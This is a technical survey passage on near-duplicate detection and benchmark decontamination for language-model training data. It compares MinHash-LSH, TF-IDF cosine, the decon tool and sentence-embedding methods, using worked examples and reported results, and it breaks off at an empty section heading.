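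Dataset builders split documents into shards because the LSH index is large. In tests by Khan and colleagues, the index for 39 million scientific papers took more than 200 gigabytes. But a program that works on one shard at a time never compares documents in different shards. If the Olmo team assigned documents to its 32 shards without regard to content, two near-copies had a 3% chance of landing in the same one. Deduplication would then have reduced a group of ten near-copies to about nine on average, and a group of a thousand to 32, one per shard. In that case, the removal of almost a quarter of the documents suggests that many web pages belong to groups of dozens or more near-copies.

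Many near-copies survived the three passes, according to an experiment by Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) in *PUFFER*. They took 2.5 billion documents from the finished Olmo 3 pool, where 97% of the documents are web pages that had already gone through those passes. They divided the sample into 100 batches and compared each batch with itself and all earlier ones. Duplicates within a batch stayed at around 2%, but the total share removed rose from about 2% of the first batch to about 40% of the last. Some of those removals were probably false, because the system deletes a document as soon as it shares one band with an earlier document, without an exact check, and accidental matches become more likely as the history grows. But accidental matches alone can't easily explain a rise from 2% to 40%.

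**Missed pairs.** LSH also misses pairs within a shard. *FOLD* checked a standard MinHash-LSH pipeline, IBM's Data Prep Kit, against its own five-day comparison of 3 million web pages. The pipeline took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.7 or more. A missed pair does less harm in a large group of near-duplicates, because one link to any other member can be enough for the pipeline to remove a document.

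Whole-document similarity also overlooks partial copies. Near-duplicate removal for *Wieszcz-XIX* eliminated only 418 of 298,102 documents. A later test found that 180 of 2,944 documents sampled for a held-out set, about 6%, had at least half their content in the training data. Those documents were moved back to the training set.

After finding duplicate pairs, most pipelines merge them into clusters with the union-find algorithm and keep one document from each cluster. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, although A and C may be quite different.

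For example, suppose a text has 49 words and no repeated 5-grams, and we edit it in nine steps, replacing the 5th word, then the 10th, and so on up to the 45th, each time with a word that is new to the text. Counting the original, this gives ten versions. Consecutive versions have a 5-gram Jaccard similarity of exactly 0.8, so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 links all ten in a chain. But the first and third versions have a similarity of only 0.64, and the first and last have no 5-gram in common. A pipeline that merges chains keeps one version and deletes the other nine. Checking the exact similarity of each linked pair does not help, because every linked pair does reach 0.8.

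Chains matter less when clusters are small. In *SomaliWeb v1*, 82,679 clusters covered 196,575 documents, an average of 2.4 documents each. The risk is greater in raw web text, where widely shared boilerplate can link many otherwise different pages. The Olmo team's stricter settings for large groups probably helped, because 200 bands of 31 rows link a pair with a similarity of 0.8 only 18% of the time, but a pair with a similarity of 0.9 almost always.

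### Corpora that keep growing

The usual pipeline processes a fixed collection once. Common Crawl adds billions of pages a month, and a dataset builder who wants to use them must either rerun the whole pipeline or keep an index of the documents already accepted. Three recent systems keep such an index more efficiently.

LSHBloom replaces the index with one Bloom filter per band. A Bloom filter is an array of bits that records which items a program has already seen. It always recognizes an item it has recorded, but it occasionally reports a new one as seen. Khan and colleagues tested LSHBloom on sets of 50,000 scientific papers. They made the duplicates by extracting text from the same paper with different software or by cutting texts short. Recall was between 0.7 and 0.9, virtually the same as for ordinary MinHash LSH, and precision was slightly lower. On 39 million papers, LSHBloom took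 3 hours and 11 gigabytes of disk space, while the ordinary method took 37 hours and more than 200 gigabytes. However, a Bloom filter does not store which document matched, so a dataset builder cannot run an exact check or look up the reason for a deletion. The best settings in these tests, single words with a threshold of 0.5, were unusual, probably because errors in text extraction break up longer n-grams.

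FOLD stores signatures in a graph that connects each document to similar ones. For a new document, it follows the connections to a few close neighbours and drops the document if any of them is similar enough. The FOLD paper reports recall of 0.94 to 0.97 on four datasets, with 30 million documents in the collection. Recall here is the share of the duplicates found by IBM's pipeline that FOLD also found, and IBM's pipeline found only 92% of duplicates in the smaller test on web pages. If the 92% still holds at 30 million documents, FOLD found at least about 89% of the true near-duplicates on web pages, and possibly some that IBM's pipeline missed. Its speed stayed nearly constant up to 50 million documents, at under 600 documents a second. At that rate, one machine would need more than eight months for the 12.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pass.

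PUFFER, from the company Zyphra, stores the LSH bands as sorted lists on disk, using 128 bytes per document. It indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours, excluding signature computation, and Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion. Yang, Aldape and Millidge showed that its decisions match those of ordinary LSH, but they did not measure recall against true Jaccard similarity. The banding formula suggests that, with the 16 bands of 8 rows used in most of their tests, PUFFER would catch 95% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8. It would also delete a document in 24% of pairs at 0.6, because it has no exact similarity check.

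The two systems also treat chains differently. FOLD indexes only the documents it keeps. PUFFER also keeps the bands of documents that it deleted for matching an earlier release, so that a builder can later withdraw a whole dataset, for example after a licensing complaint, without rebuilding the index. It can therefore delete a new document for resembling a text that is no longer in the corpus. If the ten versions of the 49-word text arrived in order, one per release, FOLD would keep every second version, five in all, provided its similarity scores were accurate. PUFFER would usually keep only the first.

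## TF-IDF cosine similarity: weighted word counts

MinHash and LSH reduce the computation needed for n-gram matching, but they keep its main weakness, which is that every changed word counts the same, whether it is "the" or the number the answer depends on. TF-IDF cosine similarity gives more weight to words that few documents contain, and it ignores word order. The weighting comes from search engines, which used it to rank results.

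### From word counts to a cosine

The formulas here follow the *Feature extraction* chapter of the user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine learning library. The calculation has four steps.

1. Count the terms. The term frequency tf(t, d) is the number of times the term t occurs in the document d. In P0, "tom" and "apples" occur twice and eleven other words once.
2. Weight each term by its inverse document frequency, or idf. If a collection has N documents and df(t) of them contain t, then

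   idf(t) = ln((1 + N) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in all of them gets an inverse document frequency (idf) weight of 1, a word in one document out of a hundred gets 5.6, and a word in a single document gets 14.1. Each term's frequency in a document (tf) is multiplied by its idf, and the resulting vector is divided by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Otherwise long documents would score highly just because they contain more words. Multiplying two of these vectors term by term and adding up the products gives the cosine of the angle between them.

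In one line, with a and b for the weighted counts before the division by length:

cos(A, B) = Σ aₜbₜ / (√Σ aₜ² × √Σ bₜ²)

The result is 0 if the texts share no term and 1 if they contain the same terms in the same proportions. A text pasted twice into one file therefore scores 1 against a single copy.

Implementations differ in details that can change the score. The 1s inside scikit-learn's logarithm have the same effect as an extra document that contains every term once, which prevents division by zero. The 1 after the logarithm keeps very common words in the vector, whereas the plainer formula ln(N/df) gives a word that occurs in every document a weight of zero. Some implementations also replace tf with 1 + ln(tf), so that a word with 50 occurrences counts 4.9 times as much as a word with one. This matters for long pages but hardly at all for prompts. On otherwise unweighted counts, it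 lowers the score of P1 against P0 only from 0.947 to 0.940.

Zeynalov and Mammadli (2026), in *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models*, propose a complete procedure for text messages but did not run it. It weights single words and pairs of adjacent words by 1 + log(tf) and log(N/df), then goes through the messages in order and discards any whose cosine with a message already kept is at least about 0.9. Comparing only with kept messages, as in FOLD, avoids deleting whole chains.

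### Scores for the test prompts

With raw counts, every idf is 1. The squared length of P0 is 19, because "tom" and "apples" contribute 4 each and the other eleven words contribute 1 each. P1 replaces "buys" with "gets", which reduces the dot product with P0 to 18, so their cosine is 18/19, or 0.95. P2 ("sells") gets the same score. P3 changes two numbers and scores 17/19, or 0.89.

Now suppose that the numbers and the verbs "buys", "gets" and "sells" have an idf of 3 and every other word has an idf of 1. The three words in P0 with an idf of 3 contribute 9 each, so its squared length rises to 43. The cosine similarity to P0 falls to 34/43, or 0.79, for P1 and P2, and to 25/43, or 0.58, for P3. The table also includes a weighting in which only the verbs have an idf of 3, and one that scikit-learn's formula computes from the six short prompts P0 to P5.

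| Prompt | Relation to P0 | Raw counts | Numbers and verbs 3 | Only verbs 3 | Fitted on P0 to P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | light edit ("gets") | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| P2 | changed instance ("sells") | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| P3 | changed instance (new numbers) | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| P4 | paraphrase | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| P5 | light edit (sentences swapped) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

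P5 scores exactly 1 under every weighting because it has the same words as P0, though no n-gram rule at a 0.80 Jaccard threshold caught it. P4, the paraphrase, scores above the zero it got from 3-grams because shared words count even when they are not adjacent. But its score is the lowest in every column, so any threshold low enough to catch it also removes P2 and P3.

P6, the long page that quotes P0, scores almost as low on cosine similarity as on Jaccard similarity. If its other 985 words are all different and none occurs in P0, the cosine on raw counts is √(19/1004), or 0.14. Repeated words on the page would lower it further.

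Cosine similarity is less sensitive to single edits than 3-gram overlap is. If an editor replaces a word with another of the same idf, the score falls by that word's share of the vector's squared length. At a threshold of 0.9, the text still counts as a duplicate if that share is at most a tenth. With raw counts, a text of ten different words is long enough, whereas the 3-gram rule at 0.8 requires at least 29 words. If the replaced word has an idf of 3 and the rest have 1, however, the cosine rule requires 82 words.

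### The weights depend on the corpus

P1 scores higher than P3 in three of the columns and much lower in the fourth, although the texts are the same. With weights from a corpus where particular numbers are rare, a builder could set a threshold that removes P1 and keeps P3. If the weights came from a corpus where 30 and 12 are common and verbs are rare, the same threshold would remove P3 and keep P1.

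The last column also separates P1 from P2, but only because "gets" happens to occur in P4 as well as P1. Its idf is therefore lower than that of "sells", and a replacement word with a lower weight reduces the score less. Without P4, P1 and P2 would score the same again. In a large corpus, replacing the verb with "acquires", which keeps the meaning, would probably lower the score more than replacing it with "loses", which changes the meaning, because "acquires" is the rarer word.

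Unlike an n-gram score, a TF-IDF score depends on every document used to compute the weights, so it changes as the dataset grows. To reproduce a deletion, a builder has to save the vocabulary and the weights. Readers also need these to interpret a reported score precisely, though some scores are low enough to be informative without them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a highest cosine of 0.083 between its training tasks and benchmark tasks, which rules out copied descriptions under most weightings.

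The fitting corpus also determines the vocabulary. scikit-learn ignores any word that did not occur in the documents used for fitting. If a builder fits the weights only on training data, the test questions "Where was Vercingetorix born?" and "Where was Boudica born?" get identical vectors when neither name occurs in that data. Fitting on both sets together avoids this.

The dependence on the corpus also makes the method useful. Two prompts that open with the same 20-word instruction and then ask different five-word questions have a raw-count cosine of 20/25, or 0.8, if no word repeats within a prompt. If every prompt in the dataset opens with that instruction, its words have an idf of 1, and with an idf of 5 for the question words, the cosine falls to 20/145, or 0.14. Under ln(N/df), it would be 0. An n-gram filter would need a special rule to ignore the instruction, whereas TF-IDF gives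 it little weight automatically. But if only these two prompts in a large dataset share the instruction, its words may weigh as much as the question words, and the cosine rises again.

### Single words, word pairs and characters

A term can be more than one word. In scikit-learn's example, "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" get the same vector because they contain the same words. Adding pairs of adjacent words as terms makes the vectors different, because "is this" occurs in only one of the sentences. With single words and pairs all weighted equally, P5 scores 0.97 instead of 1. P1 and P2 fall from 0.95 to 0.91, P3 from 0.89 to 0.82 and P4 from 0.38 to 0.24. Each replaced word now also changes two pairs, so the scores move part of the way towards n-gram overlap.

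Counting character sequences instead of whole words helps match misspellings and words with different endings. An older edition of scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* compares "words" with the typo "wprds". They don't match as whole words, but when split into pairs of characters, with a space added at each end, each has six pairs and they share four, which gives a cosine of 0.67. Character sequences would also match "apple" with "apples", which word counts treat as unrelated.

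Character sequences are also useful for languages that do not put spaces between words. scikit-learn's default rule treats each unbroken run of letters and digits as a word, so a Chinese clause without punctuation becomes one long "word", and changing a single character produces a different one. Using character sequences or a suitable word splitter avoids this.

### Digits that disappear

The default rule also drops single digits, which builders of maths datasets are likely to overlook. According to scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer* reference page, the default pattern keeps only tokens of two or more letters or digits and treats punctuation as a separator. "Tom has 3 apples and buys 5 today" and "Tom has 7 apples and buys 2 today" therefore have a cosine of exactly 1, whatever the weights.

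The damage goes beyond single digits:

- In "1,000" and "2,000", the comma splits off the first digit, and both numbers become "000".
- "Solve x + 3 = 7" and "Solve x − 5 = 9" both shrink to the word "solve".
- "Sort a list in C" and "Sort a list in R" become the same text, because the names of the two programming languages have one letter each.

P0 has two-digit numbers, so the scores in the table are unaffected. In a set of primary-school problems, however, a filter with these settings could reduce many different problems to one per template. Changing one character in the pattern fixes this by making it accept tokens of any length, as scikit-learn does in its own example with word pairs. The changed pattern still discards symbols such as + and −.

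### Synonyms, reversals and rare names

TF-IDF treats synonyms such as "buys" and "purchases" as unrelated words. For this reason, Zeynalov and Mammadli expect their filter to miss spam in which the sender has swapped many words or phrases, and they suggest adding sentence embeddings. Each substitution in Yang and colleagues' reworded test questions would also lower their similarity to the originals.

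TF-IDF cosine similarity can also give high scores to texts with different meanings. When the features are single words, "Ann gives Tom five apples" and "Tom gives Ann five apples" score 1. "Which of these is a mammal?" and "Which of these is not a mammal?" score 0.93 on raw counts. Weighting can raise the score further because "not" is one of the most common words in English and so gets a low weight. If "mammal" has an idf of 3 and the other words 1, the score rises to 0.97. Words such as "before", "after", "more" and "less" also get low weights, although they often determine the answer.

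A rare name can dominate a short prompt. Suppose a dataset contains the questions "Where was Vercingetorix born?" and "How did Vercingetorix die?". If only one document in a million contains the name and each of the other words occurs in about one document in seven, the name has a weight of 14.1 and the other words about 3. The cosine similarity is then 199/226, or 0.88, although the questions share only one word out of four. A filter with a threshold of 0.85 would delete one of them. The scikit-learn documentation warns that TF-IDF values for very short texts are likely to be noisy, and suggests recording only whether a word occurs. That would not help here, because every word already occurs only once and the high similarity comes from the name's idf.

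TF-IDF needs no neural network, and its vectors take little space to store because almost all their entries are zero. scikit-learn's guide describes a typical collection of 10,000 emails with about 100,000 different words, of which each email uses 100 to 1,000. Comparing every pair is feasible for collections of that size. On web-scale data, the number of comparisons grows quadratically, as it does for exact Jaccard similarity, and an index from words to documents does not help much if it includes words that nearly every document contains.

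### Decon: containment with rare sequences weighted up

The idf weighting can also be useful without the cosine. Decon applies it to containment, which copes with long pages like P6. An appendix to *Olmo 3* sets out the scoring. Let U_e be the distinct n-grams in the test question and U_t those in the matching stretch of the training document. The overlap is

O = (sum of idf over the n-grams in both U_t and U_e) / (sum of idf over all n-grams in U_e)

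If all n-grams had the same idf, this would be ordinary containment. Suppose a question has ten common n-grams (such as "which of the following is") with an idf of 2 and ten rare ones with an idf of 8. A training text that shares only the common n-grams has a containment of 0.5 but an overlap of 20/100, or 0.2. A text that shares only the rare ones has an overlap of 0.8.

Decon computes these weights when it builds its index of test items, so they apparently reflect how common a sequence is among the benchmarks rather than on the web. A stock phrase that is common online but occurs in only one test question would count as rare. Adding a benchmark to the index could also change the scores for the others.

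The tool splits each test item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage to read, and scores each part separately. The total is a weighted average:

| Parts of the test item | Question | Answer | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.00 | | |
| Question and answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| Question and passage | 0.85 | | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The passage has little weight because it often comes from a public reference work, which can appear in a training set without indicating contamination. If the question is short, with N < 20 distinct n-grams, decon multiplies its weight by 0.5 + 0.5 × N/20 and redistributes the remainder to the other parts.

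For a dataset of questions and answers, decon also requires the answer to appear near the matched question. This rule separates P1 from P2. P0 has 11 word 5-grams, so its question weight falls from 0.75 to 0.58 and its answer weight rises to 0.42. P1 keeps 6 of the 11. If the n-grams have equal weights and the training text gives the answer 42, P1 scores 0.58 × 6/11 + 0.42, or 0.74. The answers to P2 and P3 are 18 and 62, so their answer parts score 0 and neither can count as contamination at any threshold. A page like P6 counts only if it gives the answer close to the question.

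A length penalty then scales down the scores of short items, measured by the total length of the question, answer and passage, unless the score is exactly 1. The appendix does not give the formula for the scaling factor, but for an item as short as P0, little besides an exact copy will pass the threshold. This seems reasonable because short phrases often recur by chance.

One formula in the appendix is probably a misprint. It multiplies the question overlap by a factor that is 1 up to a length of 20, falls steadily to 0.8 at 50 and stays there. This makes matching harder for long texts, and even a word-for-word copy of a long question would get a score of only 0.8. But the text above the formula states that short texts require stronger matches. The names of the two settings, `perfect_match_decay_start` and `perfect_match_decay_end`, also suggest that a short question must match perfectly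 and that the requirement relaxes as the length grows from 20 to 50. Anyone who reimplements the tool should follow the code rather than the formula.

Decon is fast because the benchmarks are tiny compared with the training data, so the index fits in memory and most lookups find nothing. The sample run in allenai's *Decon*, the project's code page, processed 5.2 million documents in under four minutes, including index building, and flagged 1,851.

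### What K2-Horizon changed and removed

How many edits the K2 team's settings tolerate (8-grams for questions and a threshold of 0.85) follows from the weights. Take a question with m distinct n-grams of equal idf, where m is at least 20, and a training text that repeats the answer in full. Replacing one token in the interior removes n of the n-grams, so before any length penalty the score is

0.25 + 0.75 × (m − n)/m

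This reaches 0.85 if m is at least 5n. To remain a match after one changed token, a question needs 29 tokens with 5-grams and 47 with 8-grams. Longer n-grams produce fewer accidental matches but miss more edited copies of short questions.

By the same formula, a question with one changed interior token can reach 0.95 only if it has at least 127 tokens. Few test questions are that long, so most of the roughly 172,000 removed matches scoring 0.95 or higher in *K2-Horizon* are probably verbatim copies. The other 25,000 or so, about 13% of the total, scored between 0.85 and 0.95. An unknown number of edited copies that scored just below 0.85 stayed in the data.

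MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro account for 84.6% of the matches. The 5,218 GSM8K matches come from only 966 documents, an average of more than five test questions each. These documents look like collections of problems, so deleting them entirely, as the team did, probably loses little of value. The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. A developer who tests K2-Horizon on one of the other benchmarks should check for contamination again.

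Contamination rates from different projects are hard to compare, even with the same tool. *FLUX* (2026), a web dataset, used decon to check about 62 million documents and found 117 that contained MMLU questions. The sample run on the code page found 278 in 5.2 million, a rate about 28 times as high. Differences in the source data, the earlier filtering or the threshold could each explain the gap.

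To measure how removing contaminated data affected test scores, the Olmo team trained one model on the decontaminated data and another on the original during midtraining, a later stage of training on 100 billion tokens of selected data. Much of the contamination was in existing public datasets, some of which contained complete test or validation sets with template text inserted between the question and the answer. Decon can still detect these copies because it scores the parts of an item separately.

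Scores were clearly lower without the contamination on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. Part of that drop may come from false removals. The team removed every portion of each benchmark, including the training portions, which for DROP meant more than 60,000 examples. The K2 team counted only matches with the test questions for GSM8K.

On GSM8K, by contrast, the model trained on the clean version of the Olmo data scored higher, even though Decon found that the whole benchmark had leaked into the original. The Olmo team cites an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, who had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked problems being in a different format from the one used in the test.

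## Sentence embeddings: comparing meaning

N-gram overlap and TF-IDF both fail on P4, the paraphrase about Tom's apples, because they depend on shared wording. With sentence embeddings, a neural network called the encoder turns each text into a vector, usually of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, and the similarity score is again the cosine between two vectors. The individual numbers don't correspond to terms as they do in TF-IDF, so two texts can score high even if they share almost no words.

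### From a text to one vector

An encoder splits a text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each. Its layers then update every token's vector by mixing in the vectors of the other tokens, a process called attention. The network computes the mixing proportions separately for each text. By the last layer, the vector for "buys" in P0 also carries information about Tom, the apples and the numbers.

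A final step, pooling, reduces the token vectors to one vector for the whole text. Some encoders average them (mean pooling), and others keep only the vector of a special start token or of the last token. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) looked for copies among old newspaper articles and found that mean pooling worked significantly better than the start token with the same general language model.

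### Training on pairs

To make paraphrases land close together, developers use contrastive training. They give the encoder pairs of texts labelled "same" or "different" and adjust the network so that the vectors of "same" pairs move together and those of "different" pairs move apart. Silcock and colleagues used a simple version. If d is 1 minus the cosine of a pair, the pair adds the following to the error that training reduces:

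- d², if the two articles are copies
- (0.2 − d)², if they are different articles and d is below 0.2
- nothing, if they are different articles and d is 0.2 or more

Two copies with a cosine of 0.7 therefore add 0.09 to the loss, and two different articles with a cosine of 0.9 add 0.01. Training stops pushing two different articles apart once their cosine falls to 0.8.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) shows the benefit by comparing the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". They share no 3-gram, and their cosine on raw word counts is 0.67. Human raters put their similarity at 0.96 out of 1, and nine encoders scored the pair between 0.82 and 0.95. P4 is a paraphrase of the same kind, with the same person, objects and quantities as P0, so an encoder should place the two close together.

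### Pairs that the search never compares

Comparing every pair of vectors is feasible for small datasets. *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) scored all of the about 217 million pairs among 20,835 open problems collected from mathematical papers and websites. For larger sets, builders use an index that finds a vector's nearest neighbours without comparing it with every other vector. One common design divides the vectors into cells and searches only the few cells closest to the query. This search is approximate because it can miss a near-duplicate in a cell it did not search. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses approximate search from the FAISS library if it is installed and otherwise compares every pair.

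*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023), a method from Meta, computes an embedding for each document and groups the embeddings with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres. It compares pairs only within a cluster, and from each group of duplicates it keeps the document least similar to the cluster's centre. With k clusters of equal size, this reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about k, which was 11,000 for the paper's text data.

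SemDeDup compares texts only within a cluster, so it misses near-copies that fall into different clusters. MinHash LSH gives a pair a chance to match in each band, whereas SemDeDup gives it only one. Abbas and colleagues tried 10,000, 50,000 and 70,000 clusters on image data, and the accuracy of the resulting models stayed between 66.6% and 67.1%. This is weak evidence about missed pairs, because they kept 40% of the images each time. They generally chose the similarity threshold to reach a target dataset size, testing values on a tenth of the clusters. A SemDeDup threshold may therefore reflect a training budget more than a judgment about which texts are duplicates.

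Computing embeddings usually takes longer than the search. Silcock and colleagues deduplicated 10 million articles in 11 hours and 45 minutes on one graphics card, and most of that time was spent computing the embeddings. At the same rate, the 12.7 billion web documents in the MinHash pass for *Olmo 3* would take one card about 20 months, or 64 cards about ten days. A large developer could afford that, so cost alone doesn't explain why MinHash is still the usual choice for pretraining data.

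### SemDeDup and MinHash on C4

Abbas and colleagues compared SemDeDup with the MinHash-based method of Lee and colleagues by training 125-million-parameter models on C4 deduplicated each way. When both methods removed about 4% of the documents, the models performed about equally well, which Abbas and colleagues expected because so little of the data had changed. SemDeDup could remove 20% and still match the MinHash baseline, which shows that these small models could do without much of C4. However, Abbas and colleagues did not test MinHash at 20%, so the experiment does not show that embeddings chose which documents to remove better than MinHash with a looser matching threshold would have.

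They also used an encoder that few people would now choose. Their embeddings were the last-token vectors of OPT-125M, a small general language model with no contrastive training. NVIDIA, which offers SemDeDup in its data-preparation software, advises against models such as OPT for this purpose and recommends ones trained for sentence embeddings. A better encoder might have widened SemDeDup's advantage.

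Later projects mostly run embeddings after MinHash. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which presents a language model for manufacturing texts, used MinHash with 20 bands of 20 rows and then SemDeDup, and the two together removed about 80% of the documents. By the banding formula, those MinHash settings catch only 21% of pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, so much of what SemDeDup removed may have been ordinary near-copies that a looser MinHash would have caught.

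The Reflection team deduplicated its pretraining data without embeddings. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes exact hashing, then MinHash, then an edit-distance check, which counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one document into the other. To save time, the team skipped this check for some very repetitive clusters and very long documents.

### Negation and reversed instructions

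Cao's polar bear example also includes a negation of the first sentence. Eight of the nine encoders gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally, so no threshold could have removed the paraphrase while keeping the negated headline.

To measure how common this is, Cao took sentence pairs from a benchmark with human similarity ratings, used software to negate the first sentence of each pair, and tested ten encoders. The negated sentence came out closer to the original than the paraphrase did in about 23% of cases among pairs rated between 0.8 and 1, and in 52% among pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8.

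Small changes are harder to detect in longer sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a multilingual encoder. A 44-word sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with a copy that added "not", but only 0.96 with a harmless variant that differed by two words.

In all these tests, a negated sentence keeps nearly all the original words while a paraphrase replaces many of them, so a low score for the paraphrase could come from the new wording rather than from insensitivity to negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separated the two effects by pairing each of 20 texts with four others, which gave either the same or the opposite decision in either similar or different words. Nine encoder configurations scored the resulting 80 pairs.

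Frias reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same decision scores above a randomly chosen pair with opposite decisions, so chance is 0.5. When Frias held the amount of shared wording constant, the configurations ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and the two best reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling a complete reversal from a paraphrase, so some encoders do represent the difference. When Frias compared reversals in similar words with agreements in different words, which is how people usually write them, AUROC was 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning every reversal scored above every agreement.

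P2, which has one changed verb, and P4 are related in the same way. On this evidence, many encoders would probably put P2 closer to P0 than P4 is, so a threshold that removes P4 would also remove P2.

Frias also tested a deduplication filter from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, at its default threshold of 0.95. The filter dropped the text that disagreed with its neighbour 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the encoder. These percentages are rough because the corpora are small, come from a single project and were labelled by one person.

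*ALEE* (2026) tests encoders in many languages on sentences that differ by one small edit. Across its three datasets, encoders detected negation most reliably. They did worse when the edit swapped who did what to whom or replaced a word with its opposite or a more general term. "Buys" and "sells" are opposites, so P2 belongs to one of the harder groups. No encoder had perfect accuracy on any dataset.

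### Numbers

Frias audited a working system that used cosine similarity to check that a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. Changed quantities were among the worst cases. A faithful rewording scored higher than an instruction with a changed quantity or unit only 16% of the time in one set of test texts and 7% in the other.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 1,000 finance questions. Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number, and the encoder had to place the correct answer closer to the question. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", one answer gave a ratio of 220 and the other 180. Thirteen encoders averaged 54% accuracy over 18 versions of the dataset with numbers in different formats, compared with 50% for guessing.

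Large encoders built from language models did slightly better than small ones, at 56% against 51%. They did best on short numbers. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest, scored 62.5% with one-digit numbers, 55.1% with two-digit numbers (the kind in P0 and P3) and 52.3% with four-digit numbers. Its score rose to 71% when such numbers were written in the form "8 percentage". Deng and colleagues suspect that training rewards overall similarity between sentences and passages, and that details such as numbers get lost.

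The task is harder than telling two numbers apart, because the encoder also has to represent which of them is "above 200", so it could give the two answers quite different vectors and still fail. Deduplication depends on the cosine between the two answers, which this test does not measure. Still, the answers share every word except the number, and together with Frias's result this makes it unlikely that a usual threshold would separate P3 from P0.

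### The same topic or the same template

Abbas and colleagues looked at what SemDeDup removed from C4. At strict thresholds, it removed pages built on a common template, typically with only a place or a name changed. At looser thresholds, it also thinned out a cluster of mostly Nike shoe advertisements, which did not necessarily share a template or any exact wording. Losing the advertisements probably does no harm, but embedding similarity does not distinguish texts that make the same statement from texts that are only about the same thing. That difference matters for maths problems or questions about different people.

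The borderline pairs that Son and colleagues printed from their collection of maths problems show how fine the difference can be. They used Qwen3-Embedding-8B and treated two problems as duplicates if their cosine exceeded 0.9, a cut-off they chose after reading borderline pairs. GPT-5.5 judged three pairs just below it to be different problems, and it was clearly right:

- Two problems concern the Siegel disk, a region that certain quadratic functions rotate. One asks whether its boundary can fail to be a simple closed curve, and the other asks whether the boundary can be a perfectly smooth one.
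- Two problems concern a property of solid shapes that has to do with turning them inside a larger shape. One asks for a three-dimensional shape without the property, and the other asks for a shape with it, in three or more dimensions, besides the two known kinds.
- Two problems ask whether a family of functions is "normal", but they differ in the type of function allowed and in the range of an exponent.

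The table sets these pairs beside the scored sentences from the other papers.

| Pair | Relation | Encoder | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear headline and its rewording | paraphrase | nine encoders | 0.82 to 0.95 | Cao |
| Polar bear headline and its negation | opposite | nine encoders | 0.93 to 0.97 | Cao |
| Funding "may" or "may not" be available | opposite | SONAR | 0.98 | *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* |
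| "Withhold" or "administer" the study drug | opposite | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 0.96 | Frias |
| Two Siegel disk problems | different problems | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.8990 | Son and colleagues |
| Two problems on turning shapes | different problems | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.8997 | Son and colleagues |
| Two problems on normal families | different problems | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.8996 | Son and colleagues |

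Son and colleagues present the three maths pairs as support for a cautious threshold. The pairs show that a cut-off of 0.89 would have deleted distinct problems, but not that 0.90 is high enough. If different problems score 0.8997, some probably score 0.9001 as well, and the filter removed 6,779 problems, about a third of the collection. The paper also plots the distribution of scores, supposedly for the original 20,835 problems, but the plot covers 98,778,540 pairs, exactly the number among the 14,056 problems that survived. It therefore leaves out the pairs above the threshold, where the false removals would be.

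### Long texts

Every encoder has a maximum input length. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), any text beyond the limit is cut off without warning before the encoder computes the vector. An encoder with a limit of 512 tokens covers only the first few hundred words of a page. Two long contracts with the same first 512 tokens would get identical vectors and a cosine similarity of 1, however much they differed later.

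Encoders with longer limits still favour the beginning of a text. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document of at most 8,192 tokens and reordered them so that each article appeared in every position. They measured the cosine between the document's vector and the vector of each article on its own. The first article was represented best in six languages and with two encoders, one using mean pooling and the other a start token. The gap was smaller in English and Chinese. In the start-token encoder, the pooling token attended most to the earliest part of the text, which explains some of the effect.

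Search tests show a similar effect. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found that encoders retrieved passages less well the later the relevant text appeared in them. BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by matching words, was unaffected because it does not use word position.

P6, the page that quotes P0, is likely to score low against P0, as it did with Jaccard similarity. The quotation has no effect on the vector if it falls beyond the model's input limit, and even within the limit it is only part of the text that the vector represents.

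A dataset builder can split long documents into chunks and embed each one. The ManufactuBERT developers did this with 512-token chunks and then averaged the chunk vectors. Averaging covers the whole document but makes partial copies harder to detect. Suppose two four-chunk documents share one chunk, and all the different chunk vectors are at right angles to each other. The cosine of the averages is then 1/4. Real chunk vectors are seldom at right angles, so both this score and the scores of unrelated documents would be higher. Matching chunks one by one finds the shared chunk but requires storing and searching more vectors.

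### Scores on different scales

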